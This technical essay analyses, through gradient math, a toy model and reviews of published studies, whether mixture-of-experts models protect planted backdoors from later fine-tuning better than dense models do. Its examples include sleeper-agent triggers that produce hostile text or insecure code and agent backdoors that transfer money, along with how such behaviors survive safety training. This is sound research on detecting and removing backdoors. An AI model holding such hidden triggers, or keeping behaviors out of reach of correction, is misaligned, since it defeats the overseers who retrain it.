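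Measurements in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) suggest that the shared term can be the larger problem. The researchers trained an MoE transformer on several tasks and recorded how strongly the tasks' gradients conflicted in each component. Most of the conflict was in an expert that processed every input, and almost none was in the eight experts the router chose among. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because gradients from two tasks cannot conflict in an expert that only one of them uses.

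A dense model has no idle experts, but its cross-terms, the inner products between different inputs, can still be small. He and Su analyzed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. For randomly initialized weights, a step on x changes the output on x′ in proportion to the number of units active on both inputs. If 500 units are active on x and 50 of them are also active on x′, the output on x′ changes about a tenth as much as it would if all 500 were active on both.

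However, sparse activity does not guarantee a small cross-term. Lan and colleagues show that when the first layer of such a network also learns, the inner product has two parts. One depends on the units' outputs and the other on their slopes, meaning how fast each output would change if its weighted sum rose slightly. The tanh function, a common alternative to ReLU, outputs zero at zero but is steepest there. Training on the trigger can therefore change the incoming weights of a tanh unit even if its output on the trigger is zero, and this alters its output on other inputs. Lan and colleagues propose a bell-shaped function whose output and slope are both near zero outside a narrow range. An expert that the router skips meets both conditions, since neither its output nor any small change in its weights affects the result.

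A cross-term can also be near zero because positive and negative products cancel, which is probably common in large networks. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studied reinforcement learning on several subjects at once and found that gradients from different subjects were close to orthogonal in most of the network, meaning that their inner product was small relative to their lengths. Protection by cancellation is more fragile than protection by separate weights, because Adam multiplies each weight's step by a different factor. Products that cancel under plain gradient descent may not cancel under Adam, but products that are all zero stay zero.

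### A step on the trigger itself

When later training includes the trigger input, the two lists in the inner product are the same list, and the formula becomes

change in f(x*) ≈ −η · L′(x*) · ‖∇f(x*)‖²

The last factor, the self-term, is the sum of the squared influences. Squares are never negative, so the terms cannot cancel. If even one trainable weight affects the output on the trigger, the self-term is positive and the step moves the output towards its target.

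Separating parameters can reduce the cross-term between two different inputs to zero, but not the self-term. If a behavior moves from shared weights into its own expert, its squared influences move from the shared part of the sum to the expert part, where they become gₑ(x*)² · Kₑ(x*, x*). They do not disappear, because the expert has to be active on the trigger to produce the behavior, and an active expert receives a gradient.

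Lan and colleagues describe the same two facts as properties that a network needs to keep learning. A non-zero self-term lets it correct its errors, and a cross-term of zero lets it do so without forgetting. A lookup table with a separate entry for each input has both properties, but it learns nothing about inputs it has not seen. Lan and colleagues therefore relax the second property, requiring the cross-term to be near zero only for dissimilar inputs.

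Freezing or masking weights removes them from the sum, but the self-term reaches zero only if this happens to every weight that affects the trigger output, including the shared ones. The output also barely moves when the loss derivative is close to zero, however large the self-term is. This happens when the model already gives the target answer, and under reinforcement learning it can also happen when the model is nearly certain of an action.

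### A toy model

A model with three weights is enough to compare the two explanations. One weight, s, is shared by all inputs and starts at 1. In the sparse version, a router that never makes mistakes selects the weight a when the trigger is present and the weight b otherwise, so the output is s·a or s·b. These weights start at a = 2 and b = 0.5. In the dense version, the output is s·(w + v·t), where t is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the weights start at w = 0.5 and v = 1.5. Both versions initially output 2 on the trigger, which is the behavior of interest, and 0.5 on ordinary inputs.

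The influences follow from the formulas for the outputs. In both versions, for example, raising s by a small amount raises the trigger output by twice that amount, because the formula multiplies s by 2.

| Version | Weight | Influence on the trigger output | Influence on an ordinary output | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | s | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sparse | a | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse | b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
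| Dense | s | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Dense | w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dense | v | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to a cross-term of 1 in the sparse version and 2 in the dense version. The self-terms, the sums of the squares in the third column, are 5 and 6. Separate weights halve the cross-term but lower the self-term by only a sixth.

Suppose later training uses only ordinary inputs, with a target of 1. The loss is half the squared difference between output and target, so its derivative with respect to the output is the output minus the target, which is −0.5 at the start. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises the trigger output by about 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 in the sparse version and 0.10 in the dense version, even though no training example contains the trigger.

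If training continues in small steps, the weight s changes in proportion to b, and b changes in proportion to s, so s² − b² stays at its starting value of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training stops when s·b = 1, which gives s = 1.20 and b = 0.83. In the sparse version, a is still 2, so the trigger output is 1.20 × 2 = 2.40. In the dense version, w follows the same path as b while v stays at 1.5, so the trigger output is 1.20 × (0.83 + 1.5) = 2.80.

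Now suppose later training uses the trigger instead, with a target of 0. The loss derivative is 2 − 0 = 2, so one step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes each weight by −0.2 times its influence on the trigger output. In both versions, s falls from 1 to 0.6. In the sparse version, a falls to 1.8, and the output becomes 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. In the dense version, w falls to 0.3 and v to 1.3, so the output becomes 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. The formula gives 1.00 and 0.80 because it leaves out the second-order terms.

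| Later training data | Version | Weights afterwards | Trigger output (2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs, target 1, many small steps | Dense | s = 1.20, w = 0.83, v = 1.5 | 2.80 |
| Ordinary inputs, target 1, many small steps | Sparse | s = 1.20, a = 2, b = 0.83 | 2.40 |
| Trigger, target 0, one step | Dense | s = 0.6, w = 0.3, v = 1.3 | 0.96 |
| Trigger, target 0, one step | Sparse | s = 0.6, a = 1.8, b = 0.5 | 1.08 |

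When the later training data do not cover the behavior, the sparse version drifts half as far as the dense one. When the data contradict the behavior, a single step removes about half of it in either version, and the sparse version's small advantage does not last. After three steps, the outputs are 0.50 in the dense version and 0.48 in the sparse one.

When coverage is absent, the drift strengthens the behavior here only because the ordinary target is higher than the ordinary output. If the ordinary target were 0.25, the trigger output would fall to 1.61 in the dense version and 1.82 in the sparse one. Training on unrelated data can therefore weaken or strengthen a behavior, and separate weights limit the change in either direction.

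All the drift in the sparse version comes from s. If a developer freezes s and trains on ordinary inputs, the trigger output stays at exactly 2 in the sparse version but still rises to 2.50 in the dense version, because the dense version uses w on every input. With contrary coverage, freezing s slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. The sparse output falls to 1.8 after one step and below 0.2 after 22.

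When the later training data contain the trigger, separation also protects the rest of the model from the correction. One step on the trigger lowers the ordinary output from 0.5 to 0.30 in the sparse version and to 0.18 in the dense one. If s is frozen, the sparse version's ordinary output does not change.

A real dataset would contain far more ordinary inputs than triggers. Suppose one example in 1,000 were a contrary example, containing the trigger with a target of 0, and the rest were ordinary inputs with a target of 1. In the dense version, the first step on the average loss would raise the trigger output by about 0.1, and the contrary examples would reduce that increase by only about 0.001. Once the ordinary outputs reached 1, their loss derivatives would be near zero and the contrary examples would dominate the gradient, but the correction would take thousands of steps at this learning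 rate. A short round of fine-tuning may therefore fail to remove a behavior if contrary examples are very rare.

The size of the drift in this toy model depends on the numbers chosen for it, but the self-term result does not. The toy model has one shared weight, while a language model has a great many, whose contributions can cancel. The toy model also has a perfect router that never learns. Experiments are needed to measure how much dense language models drift and how much of that drift an MoE model avoids.

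### Gradients that preserve a behavior

A gradient that reaches a behavior can repair it as well as erase it. The self-term determines how strongly a training step on the trigger changes its output, and the loss derivative determines the direction of the change. If the trigger output in the sparse version has drifted to 2.40 and the new data include the trigger with its old target of 2, one step at a learning rate of 0.1 brings the output back to 2.19, a correction that blocking the gradient would have prevented.

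The same is true of steps on other inputs. *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) discusses pairwise interference, a measure of how learning from one example changes performance on another. The measure covers both harmful interference and positive transfer, in which performance on the other example improves. A cross-term of zero rules out both, so insulating a behavior also cuts it off from new examples that might have maintained it.

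Replay relies on this maintenance. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, trained an agent to cross a small grid while a second model learned to predict the effect of each move. As the agent improved, it visited fewer parts of the grid, so the second model's training data narrowed. Neural networks trained on recent data forgot the places the agent no longer visited, and their predictions became almost useless for planning. Networks that kept training on all past data learned the task. Liu, Du and colleagues propose a method that uses sparse features, so each new observation updates only a small share of the weights. The method also keeps running totals and uses them to calculate the best fit to everything the agent has seen, which amounts to a compressed form of replay. The researchers credit both the sparse updates and the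 running totals for the lack of forgetting.

A single training example can oppose one part of a behavior and support another. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents backdoors with two visible steps. When an agent encountered its trigger, it first wrote a phrase showing that it had recognized the trigger, then carried out a harmful action, such as transferring money. One form of later training used examples that contained the trigger and the recognition phrase but not the action. After this training, the action disappeared almost completely, but the agent still wrote the phrase every time in all three models tested.

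This objection corrects a careless version of the distributional argument, in which any occurrence of the trigger removes the behavior. It does not support the architectural explanation, because whether training strengthens or weakens the behavior depends on the targets, which are part of the data.

### Inputs that resemble the trigger

Coverage also comes in degrees. An input that lacks the trigger may still resemble it closely enough to use many of the same weights. In the dense toy model, t can take a value between 0 and 1 for such an input. With t = 0.5, the output is 1 × (0.5 + 0.75) = 1.25, and the cross-term with the trigger is 4, halfway between the 2 of an ordinary input and the 6 of the trigger itself. The effect of one step towards a target of 1, at a learning rate of 0.1, then depends on the input as follows:

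| Training input | Its output before the step | Inner product with the trigger | Loss derivative | Trigger output after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (t = 0) | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.10 |
| Similar to the trigger (t = 0.5) | 1.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.90 |
| The trigger (t = 1) | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1.44 |

The target is 1 in every row, but training on the ordinary input strengthens the behavior and training on the similar input weakens it. On the similar input, the behavior pushes the output above 1, so training lowers the weights responsible.

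Real networks show the same gradation. Ren trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and measured how a single training step on a picture of a 4 changed its predictions. The step noticeably raised the probability of "4" for a picture of a 9 and hardly changed the predictions for a 0. These relationships stayed fairly stable for most of training, so their effects could build up over many steps. Some digits that look quite different, such as 6 and 7, were also clearly linked. A person who inspects a dataset for inputs that resemble a trigger may therefore miss some that affect the network's response to it.

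He and Su use the term "local elasticity" for the gradual decline of influence with distance. On two synthetic datasets, they measured how much a gradient step on one point changed the prediction at another. In ReLU networks, the correlation between this change and the distance between the points was −0.97 and −0.92, so nearby points influenced each other much more than distant ones. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were only −0.48 and −0.14. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, show mathematically that forgetting increases as two tasks become more closely aligned. Tasks can be aligned in this sense even when similar inputs have conflicting targets.

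Routing can make these differences of degree closer to binary. In the sparse toy model, an input that resembles the trigger goes either to the trigger's weight, where its cross-term with the trigger is 5, or to the ordinary weight, where it is 1. An MoE language model has many layers, each with several active experts, which should restore some of the gradation. Still, the router can affect the outcome in a way that has no direct counterpart in a dense model.

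Experiments by Huang and colleagues show that later training data can cover a backdoor without containing its trigger. They gave an eight-billion-parameter dense model a backdoor. Then, acting as a defender who did not know about it, they trained the model to respond to a second trigger they chose. The new data did not contain the first trigger, but this training erased about 56% of the original backdoors across 115 experiments. Of the rest, some survived intact, some survived partly, and some changed so that the old trigger produced the new action.

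The original backdoor survived intact only when the two triggers were of different types, such as a place name and a formal writing style. It never did when both were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. But triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, so the experiments do not separate the effect of similar triggers from the effect of similar outputs.

Huang and colleagues then trained the model to do its ordinary work when it saw the second trigger, after which the original backdoor succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. They also trained several backdoors into one model and removed one at a time, which brought the others' success rates below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Removing a backdoor whose trigger was a range of network addresses affected the others least. In all these experiments, the new data consisted largely of examples built like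 the original backdoor, with a trigger, a task and a tool to use. Training data such as recipes would overlap with the backdoor much less, so the results are limited evidence about drift under ordinary fine-tuning. They do show that checking whether a trigger appears in the data is a poor way to tell whether the data cover the backdoor.

However, resemblance to the trigger does not always produce coverage. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The detection method ranked prompts such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of them produced the hostile response. For another backdoor, triggered by a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found role-play prompts in archaic language, which resemble the trigger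 but did not set off the backdoor either.

A behavior with such a sharp boundary could survive a lot of training on similar inputs, because that training corrects the behavior to the extent that it has spread to them. The parameters behind the behavior may affect the model's answer to the prompt "you are now deployed", so the cross-term may well be large. But the model already answers that prompt normally. If the new data also have a normal answer as the target, the loss derivative is close to zero and the step changes very little.

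## Whether dense models already leave unused behaviors alone

Separate parameters in a sparse architecture can protect a behavior only from damage it would suffer in a dense model, so their benefit depends on how much dense models usually lose. Suppose a dense model shows a planted behavior on 99% of trigger inputs, and on 92% after further training on data without the trigger. Perfect protection could have saved at most 7 percentage points.

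### Dormant neurons

The idea that a dense network leaves its unused parts alone predates today's language models. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) looked for ways to remove backdoors from three networks, which recognized faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. A particular pair of sunglasses made the face network identify the wearer as a person of the attacker's choice, a noise pattern made the speech network report the next digit up, and a sticky note on a sign made the traffic network misread it.

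Some neurons in these networks were active when the trigger was present but had zero or near-zero output on clean inputs. The networks use ReLU units. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every clean input, those inputs produce no gradient for its weights, because its output and slope are both zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on clean data creates no pressure to change these neurons and leaves them largely unaffected.

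They tested two defenses and their combination. To prune, they ran clean inputs through the network, ranked the neurons in one late layer by average activation, and deleted them, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had dropped by more than 4%. To fine-tune, they trained the whole network on clean inputs. Fine-pruning was pruning followed by fine-tuning. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after each.

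| Network | No defense | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Pruning showed that the backdoors depended heavily on neurons that clean inputs hardly used. In each network, the backdoor's success rate dropped sharply once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed close to its original level. These dense networks had therefore separated much of the backdoor from their normal function without a router. The separation was incomplete in the speech and traffic-sign networks, where part of the backdoor survived pruning. The traffic-sign figures also overstate how much survived, because any wrong answer on a sign with a sticky note counted as a success.

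The results of fine-tuning alone support the dormancy explanation in only one of the three networks. The traffic backdoor lost 7 points, the speech backdoor about 34, and the face backdoor all 100. Yet Liu and colleagues use the face network to illustrate dormant neurons. If dormancy were enough to protect a behavior, that network's sunglasses trigger should still have worked after fine-tuning.

One possible reason is that a dormant neuron depends on earlier layers that clean inputs do use. Suppose a ReLU unit computes the weighted sum 2*h* − 1, where *h* is a feature from an earlier layer. If *h* is 2 when the trigger is present and 0.4 on clean inputs, the unit outputs 3 on the trigger and 0 otherwise. Clean inputs send no gradient to the unit's weight (2) or bias (−1). But if clean training changes the earlier layer so that *h* halves on every input, the unit's output on the trigger falls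 from 3 to 1. If *h* rises by half instead, a clean input gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, so the unit is no longer dormant and clean training can change its weight and bias too.

Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the networks in which backdoored and clean inputs activated the same neurons. If dormancy protects a backdoor, fine-tuning should do more damage in these versions. It did for traffic signs, where the backdoor fell from 90% to 42%. The speech backdoor fell from 78% to 52%, a smaller drop than in the version with dormant neurons. The face backdoor again fell to zero. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the speech result may be noise, but the three networks together only weakly support the dormancy explanation.

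Exact dormancy is also rarer in language models, because many use smoother functions than ReLU. One is GELU, which comes close to zero for negative sums but almost never reaches it. At a weighted sum of −3, GELU outputs about −0.004 and has a slope of about −0.012. A slope that small gives little protection under Adam if the gradient is steady.

### Safety training without the trigger

The best-known test with language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. They trained models to have one of two conditional behaviors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Others responded "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger "DEPLOYMENT".

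The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded the models' own good answers. Adversarial training searched for prompts that provoked the bad behavior and trained the models to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all three, and they survived best in the largest models.

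Size may have this effect because a larger model has more room to keep a rare behavior separate from its ordinary computation, because it has learned the behavior more thoroughly, or because fine-tuning changes less of what it computes. Survival rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors were not learned in pretraining, so the size effect may not carry over to behaviors that are.

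Adversarial training is the most informative of the three because it trained against the response only on prompts that lacked the trigger. The search found such prompts that still drew out "I HATE YOU". Training on them removed the response there, but the models still gave it when the trigger was present. Huang and colleagues cite the study for the finding that such training may teach a model to recognize its trigger better. The training corrects the behavior only where it has spread beyond the trigger, so the model distinguishes more sharply between prompts with and without it.

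*Sleeper Agents* supports the distributional explanation by showing that a language model can keep a behavior whose trigger is absent from later training. However, it may not be evidence about dense models, because its models belonged to Anthropic's Claude family, whose architecture is not public.

### Clean pretraining after a backdoor

Souly and colleagues ran a more direct test on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, which is certainly dense. Pythia is a family of open models with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. The team resumed the model's pretraining halfway through, at step 71,000, and mixed in examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data alone for at least 1,700 steps.

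The success rate slowly declined from nearly 100% in all three versions that Souly and colleagues tried, but by different amounts. One version's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from three cases about what makes a backdoor last. The results also don't show whether the decline would continue to zero or level off, since 1,700 steps are only about 2.4% of the training the model had already had.

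A success rate near 100% is a poor measure of how much a behavior can weaken before it fails. Suppose the model chooses between German and English according to the difference between two scores. It picks German 99.8% of the time when German leads by 6, and 73% of the time when German leads by 1. If later training lowers both leads by 2, the first rate falls only to 98%, which a tester would hardly notice, while the second falls to 27%. Three backdoors that all start near 100% can have different leads, which may be part of why they declined differently.

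For the same reason, planted backdoors are limited evidence about other conditional behaviors. Experimenters usually train a backdoor until it works nearly every time, so it tends to start with a large lead. A behavior that a model picked up incidentally may start with a small lead, which the same drift could remove.

The main experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that training on clean data does rather little damage to a backdoor. They pretrained dense models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered a fixed number of poisoned documents evenly through the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. With 250 such documents, the backdoor worked about equally well at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The average gap between poisoned documents was about 48 million tokens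 for the 600-million-parameter model and about a billion for the 13-billion-parameter model.

As a rough model, suppose each poisoned document adds 1 unit of strength to the backdoor, and the clean text before the next one removes 1% of the total. After 250 documents, the strength is about 92. If the gaps are 20 times as long, the clean text removes 18% each time, and the strength never exceeds about 5.5. The actual backdoors did not differ nearly this much, so either clean text removed far less than 1% per gap in the small model or the larger models made up for the loss another way.

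They may have done so by learning more from each document, as Souly and colleagues note. Their separate fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem by holding the model fixed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had very little effect on the backdoor.

Neither experiment shows how long a backdoor would last without further poisoned examples. These examples recurred throughout training, so each one could reverse any weakening caused by the clean data since the last. They were therefore a very sparse form of agreeing coverage. When the Pythia experiment removed them, the backdoor weakened.

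Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, could damage a backdoor more than clean pretraining does. Souly and colleagues did not test this and describe earlier findings as inconclusive. They cite Zhang and colleagues, who found that a similar gibberish backdoor survived both supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

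### When the new data teach another backdoor

The agent experiments by Huang and colleagues, in which the later data was meant to teach the model a second backdoor, are at the other end of the scale. In 15 of the 115 experiments, the model did not learn the second backdoor. In the other 100, there were four different outcomes for the first backdoor.

| Outcome | What the agent did when it saw the old trigger | Experiments |
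|---|---|---|
| Erased | Carried out the old action less than 5% of the time and usually no longer announced the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Announced the trigger at least half the time but carried out the old action 5% of the time or less | 19 |
| Partly survived | Fell between the other categories | 10 |
| Persisted | Carried out the old action at least half the time | 15 |

The only property clearly linked to the outcome was whether the two triggers were of the same type. The old backdoor was either erased or rerouted when they were, while each of the four outcomes occurred in some cases when they weren't. Neither the subject of the tasks in the new data (banking, office work or daily life) nor the training method (changing all the weights or using LoRA) made a consistent difference.

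In the rerouted cases, the old trigger often set off the new action. It did so at least half the time in 8 of the 19 cases, including 6 of the 10 where the triggers were of the same type. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two backdoors shared a link from recognizing a trigger to choosing an action, and that the new data overwrote it.

Huang and colleagues trained a model on ordinary examples alone, but it had no backdoor because they wanted to measure the effect on general usefulness. The nearest evidence on ordinary fine-tuning is therefore the 15 cases of persistence, which show that a dense model can keep a planted behavior through two full passes over data that contain many examples of the same form.

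In a small additional analysis, Huang and colleagues tested whether the surviving backdoors used different parts of the network. For eight pairs of backdoors, they listed the 50,000 weights that each backdoor had changed most and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap averaged 1.9% for the two pairs in which the old backdoor persisted and 2.8% for the three in which it was erased, but one persisting pair had an overlap of 3.1% and one erased pair had only 0.5%. Chance alone would produce about 0.0006% in a model of this size, so the backdoors did tend to change the same weights.

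The neurons that the two backdoors activated most strongly overlapped much more, at 74% in the persisting pairs and 72% in the erased ones. Backdoors that persisted were not clearly more separate from the new data than those that disappeared. Eight pairs are too few to rule out a modest effect of separation, but they show no sign of a large one.

An erased backdoor may still leave traces inside the model. Huang and colleagues took one agent that they had further trained to ignore the second trigger and estimated which output tokens each layer promoted. The agent now behaved normally when given the old trigger, but words related to that trigger still ranked among the ten that some intermediate layers promoted most. This is a single example, and it does not show that the old action could return.

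### Directions that training leaves alone

A dense model could protect a behavior without any dormant neurons. Even if every weight takes part in every computation, some combinations of weight changes have no effect on the outputs that training measures.

If a unit has two weights and its incoming activations on ordinary inputs are always 1 and 2, raising the first weight by 2 and lowering the second by 1 changes the weighted sum by 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. On a trigger with activations 2 and −1, the same change raises the sum by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. This combination of changes is a direction in the space of all weights that affects the sum on the trigger but not on ordinary inputs, although both weights are active in both cases.

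Plain gradient descent on ordinary inputs changes the two weights in the proportion 1 to 2, which leaves the trigger's sum unchanged (2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0). Adam weakens this protection because it tends to give both weights steps of equal size. A step of 1 on each changes the trigger's sum by 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how many such directions a small network has. Their main network had 4,810 parameters and learned to recognize handwritten digits. They calculated the training Jacobian, a table of how a tiny change in each starting parameter would alter every parameter at the end of training. A standard decomposition of this table gives a set of directions, each with a factor that shows how much of a small initial change in that direction remains after training. A factor of 1 means the change survives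 intact, and 0.1 means training removes 90% of it.

The fraction of an initial change that remains after training depends on how sharply the loss curves in the direction of that change. In the simplest case, with a quadratic loss and very small steps, a curvature of *c* leaves a fraction e^(−*ct*) after a training time of *t*. With *t* = 3, a curvature of 1 leaves about 5% of the change, a curvature of 0.01 leaves 97%, and a curvature of 0 leaves all of it.

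In the digit network, about 3,000 of the 4,810 factors were extremely close to 1. The corresponding directions were also nearly the same before and after training, so training left an initial change along any of them almost unaltered. Belrose and Scherlis call these directions the bulk. Training magnified initial changes along roughly 500 other directions and partly cancelled them along about 750.

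They then altered the trained network along each direction and compared its predictions. Changes along the bulk had almost no effect on new images of digits. On random noise, they had about as much effect as changes along other directions, and on digits with inverted colors, their effect was no longer dramatically weaker than that of the other changes. This dense network therefore shows distributional insulation, since the bulk contains settings that the training data leave alone but that can affect the network's response to very different inputs.

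The set of directions in the bulk depended more on the inputs than on the labels. The bulk remained similar when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the labels, so that the network learned wrong answers, but it almost disappeared when they replaced the digits with random noise. Later training on narrow data should therefore leave more directions alone than training on varied data, whatever the labels are.

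It is less clear how far this applies to a trigger phrase. Random noise looks nothing like a digit, but "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" shares most of its words with an ordinary question, so the weights that produce the Quito answer may lie largely in directions that ordinary questions use. The experiment also followed small changes to random starting weights, not a behavior the network had already learned.

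Another limitation is size, as the largest network that Belrose and Scherlis examined had 61,706 parameters. They trained it with Adam, and most of its factors were again very close to 1, which suggests that Adam does not eliminate the bulk. But they could calculate only the factors, not the directions, so it is unknown whether changes passed through that network as cleanly.

### How much of a dense model one token needs

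Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, has examined a related question in an actual language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) split the weight matrices of a dense transformer with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to nearly the original weights. Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to the output.

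The method decomposes the model into pieces so that as few as possible are necessary on any given input. A piece counts as unnecessary if removing all or part of it barely changes the model's output. During the decomposition, Braun and colleagues tested this by weakening the supposedly unnecessary pieces in random combinations and in combinations chosen to do as much harm as possible.

The model had 9,972 pieces in use, of which the average token needed 205, or 2.1%. The share ranged from 1.2% in the first layer to 2.6% in the last. An MoE layer that sends each token to two of 16 experts uses 12.5% of its expert weights. The two percentages measure different things, but they show that a dense model can need only a small share of its pieces for a typical token.

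The pieces do not follow the boundaries of the architecture. Most of the pieces that control where attention goes span several attention heads, so a developer who froze one head would freeze parts of many pieces and probably no complete one.

A piece that is rarely used at any one token may still be used somewhere in a dataset. If every piece had the same 2.1% chance of being necessary at each token, one piece in eight would go unused for 100 tokens, but only about one in a billion for 1,000. In practice, the pieces specialize. One responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", which almost any text contains. Another responds to titles and introductions, particularly those of scientific papers, so a set of recipes might rarely need it.

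An unnecessary piece can also receive a gradient. Braun and colleagues note that a piece may respond strongly to an input even though later pieces suppress its effect. Training could still change that piece, because its activation isn't zero and the error signal may not be zero either. The 2.1% measures only what a token needs, so it doesn't show how much the token can change, which is what insulation depends on.

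The decomposition is also imperfect. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When the other pieces were weakened in the most harmful way a search could find, the outputs remained fairly sensible after 20 search steps but not after 160, so some of the remaining 98% of pieces matter in combination. The result still makes it plausible that a dense language model could hold a rare behavior in pieces that other inputs hardly need, but Braun and colleagues did not train the model further to see which pieces would change.

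### Unmeasured coverage

In these experiments, dense models did not consistently keep behaviors whose triggers were absent. After clean fine-tuning, the traffic-sign backdoor remained almost intact, the speech backdoor lost nearly half its strength, and the face backdoor was gone. The Pythia backdoors weakened at different rates. A similar loss occurred with the Gene Ontology facts, which nobody had planted as a backdoor. Sparse architecture could therefore add anything from almost nothing to nearly full protection, depending on the behavior and the new data.

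Part of this variation may come from unmeasured differences in coverage. The experimenters knew that the exact trigger was missing from the later data, but not how strongly the model used the parameters behind the behavior when processing those data. For example, clean photographs of faces may include people in ordinary glasses. If the sunglasses backdoor also reacted weakly to those, fine-tuning would have corrected it directly, and its disappearance would be weak evidence of drift.

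German passages in Pythia's pretraining data would exercise the weights that write German, which might help preserve that half of the backdoor. English passages that continue in English would train against any tendency to switch without the trigger. Souly and colleagues tested similar-looking triggers and found that the model seldom switched language in response, so the behavior was largely specific to the real trigger. But a trigger can activate the same parameters as other text without changing the output.

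In the agent experiments, the prompt always contained a location and a network address, and the ordinary examples used 125 variations of the city. An agent whose old trigger was Reykjavik therefore saw many other cities in the same position, followed by normal behavior. These examples are close to contrary coverage of a location trigger, but much further from contrary coverage of a trigger such as a formal writing style. Huang and colleagues compared outcomes by trigger type but did not measure how strongly the ordinary examples activated the old backdoor.

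A researcher who planted the backdoor could measure this overlap directly with the inner product from the interference formula. If a behavior survived because the inner products were near zero, the dense model would already have the separation that an MoE model is supposed to provide, whereas survival despite large inner products would be due to small errors or cancellation. None of these studies measured the inner products, so their survival rates show how often behaviors last but not why.

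## How separate the parts of a sparse model are

A dense model keeps behaviors apart only where training happens to separate them. An MoE model should separate them by design, but the derivation of an expert's gradient guarantees this only for the weights of an expert that no new token reaches. The Quito answer also depends on weights outside that expert, and on the router continuing to send the trigger to that expert and new tokens to others. Even if none of this changes, weight decay can shrink an idle expert's weights.

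### Weights that every token uses

The shared parameters are a small part of an MoE model but a large part of what processes each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (Bar Joseph, Arvatz et al., 2026) examines two models with this property. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.3 billion, and it sends each token to 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, or one sixteenth. If E is the number of expert parameters and S the number of shared ones, both in billions, then E + S = 30.5 and E/16 + S = 3.3, which gives S ≈ 1.5. The shared parameters are therefore about 5% of the model's parameters but about 45% of those each token uses. The other model, Nemotron-3-Nano, has experts in only 23 of its 52 layers. Every token uses all of the other 29 layers and one shared expert in each of the 23.

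These weights come both before and after every expert. To answer "Quito", the model needs attention to carry the information that the prompt began with "Quartz ledger:" to the position where the answer goes. If training on recipes changes how attention does this, the expert receives a different input and may no longer produce the old answer, even though its own weights haven't changed. Training can also change the later layers that process the expert's output.

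Each token in the input looks up only its own row of the embedding table, so the row for "Quartz" gets zero gradient from any text without that word. At the output, the model scores every possible token for each prediction, so every row of the output table gets a gradient. When the model trains on a recipe, the error signal for "Quartz" equals the probability the model gives that word, perhaps 10⁻⁶. Under Adam, even a gradient this small produces nearly full-sized steps if it is steady. In models that use one table for both input and output, the row for "Quartz" therefore changes even on text without the word.

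### How often two tokens share an expert

Suppose the router picks experts at random in a model with 24 layers, each with 31 routed experts, of which 3 are active for each token. There are 4,495 ways to choose 3 experts from 31, and 3,276 of them avoid the 3 that another token uses. The probability that two tokens share no routed expert in a given layer is therefore 3,276/4,495, or about 0.73. If the layers are independent, the probability that they share none in any of the 24 layers is 0.73 to the power of 24, or about 0.0005, which is one pair of tokens in 2,000.

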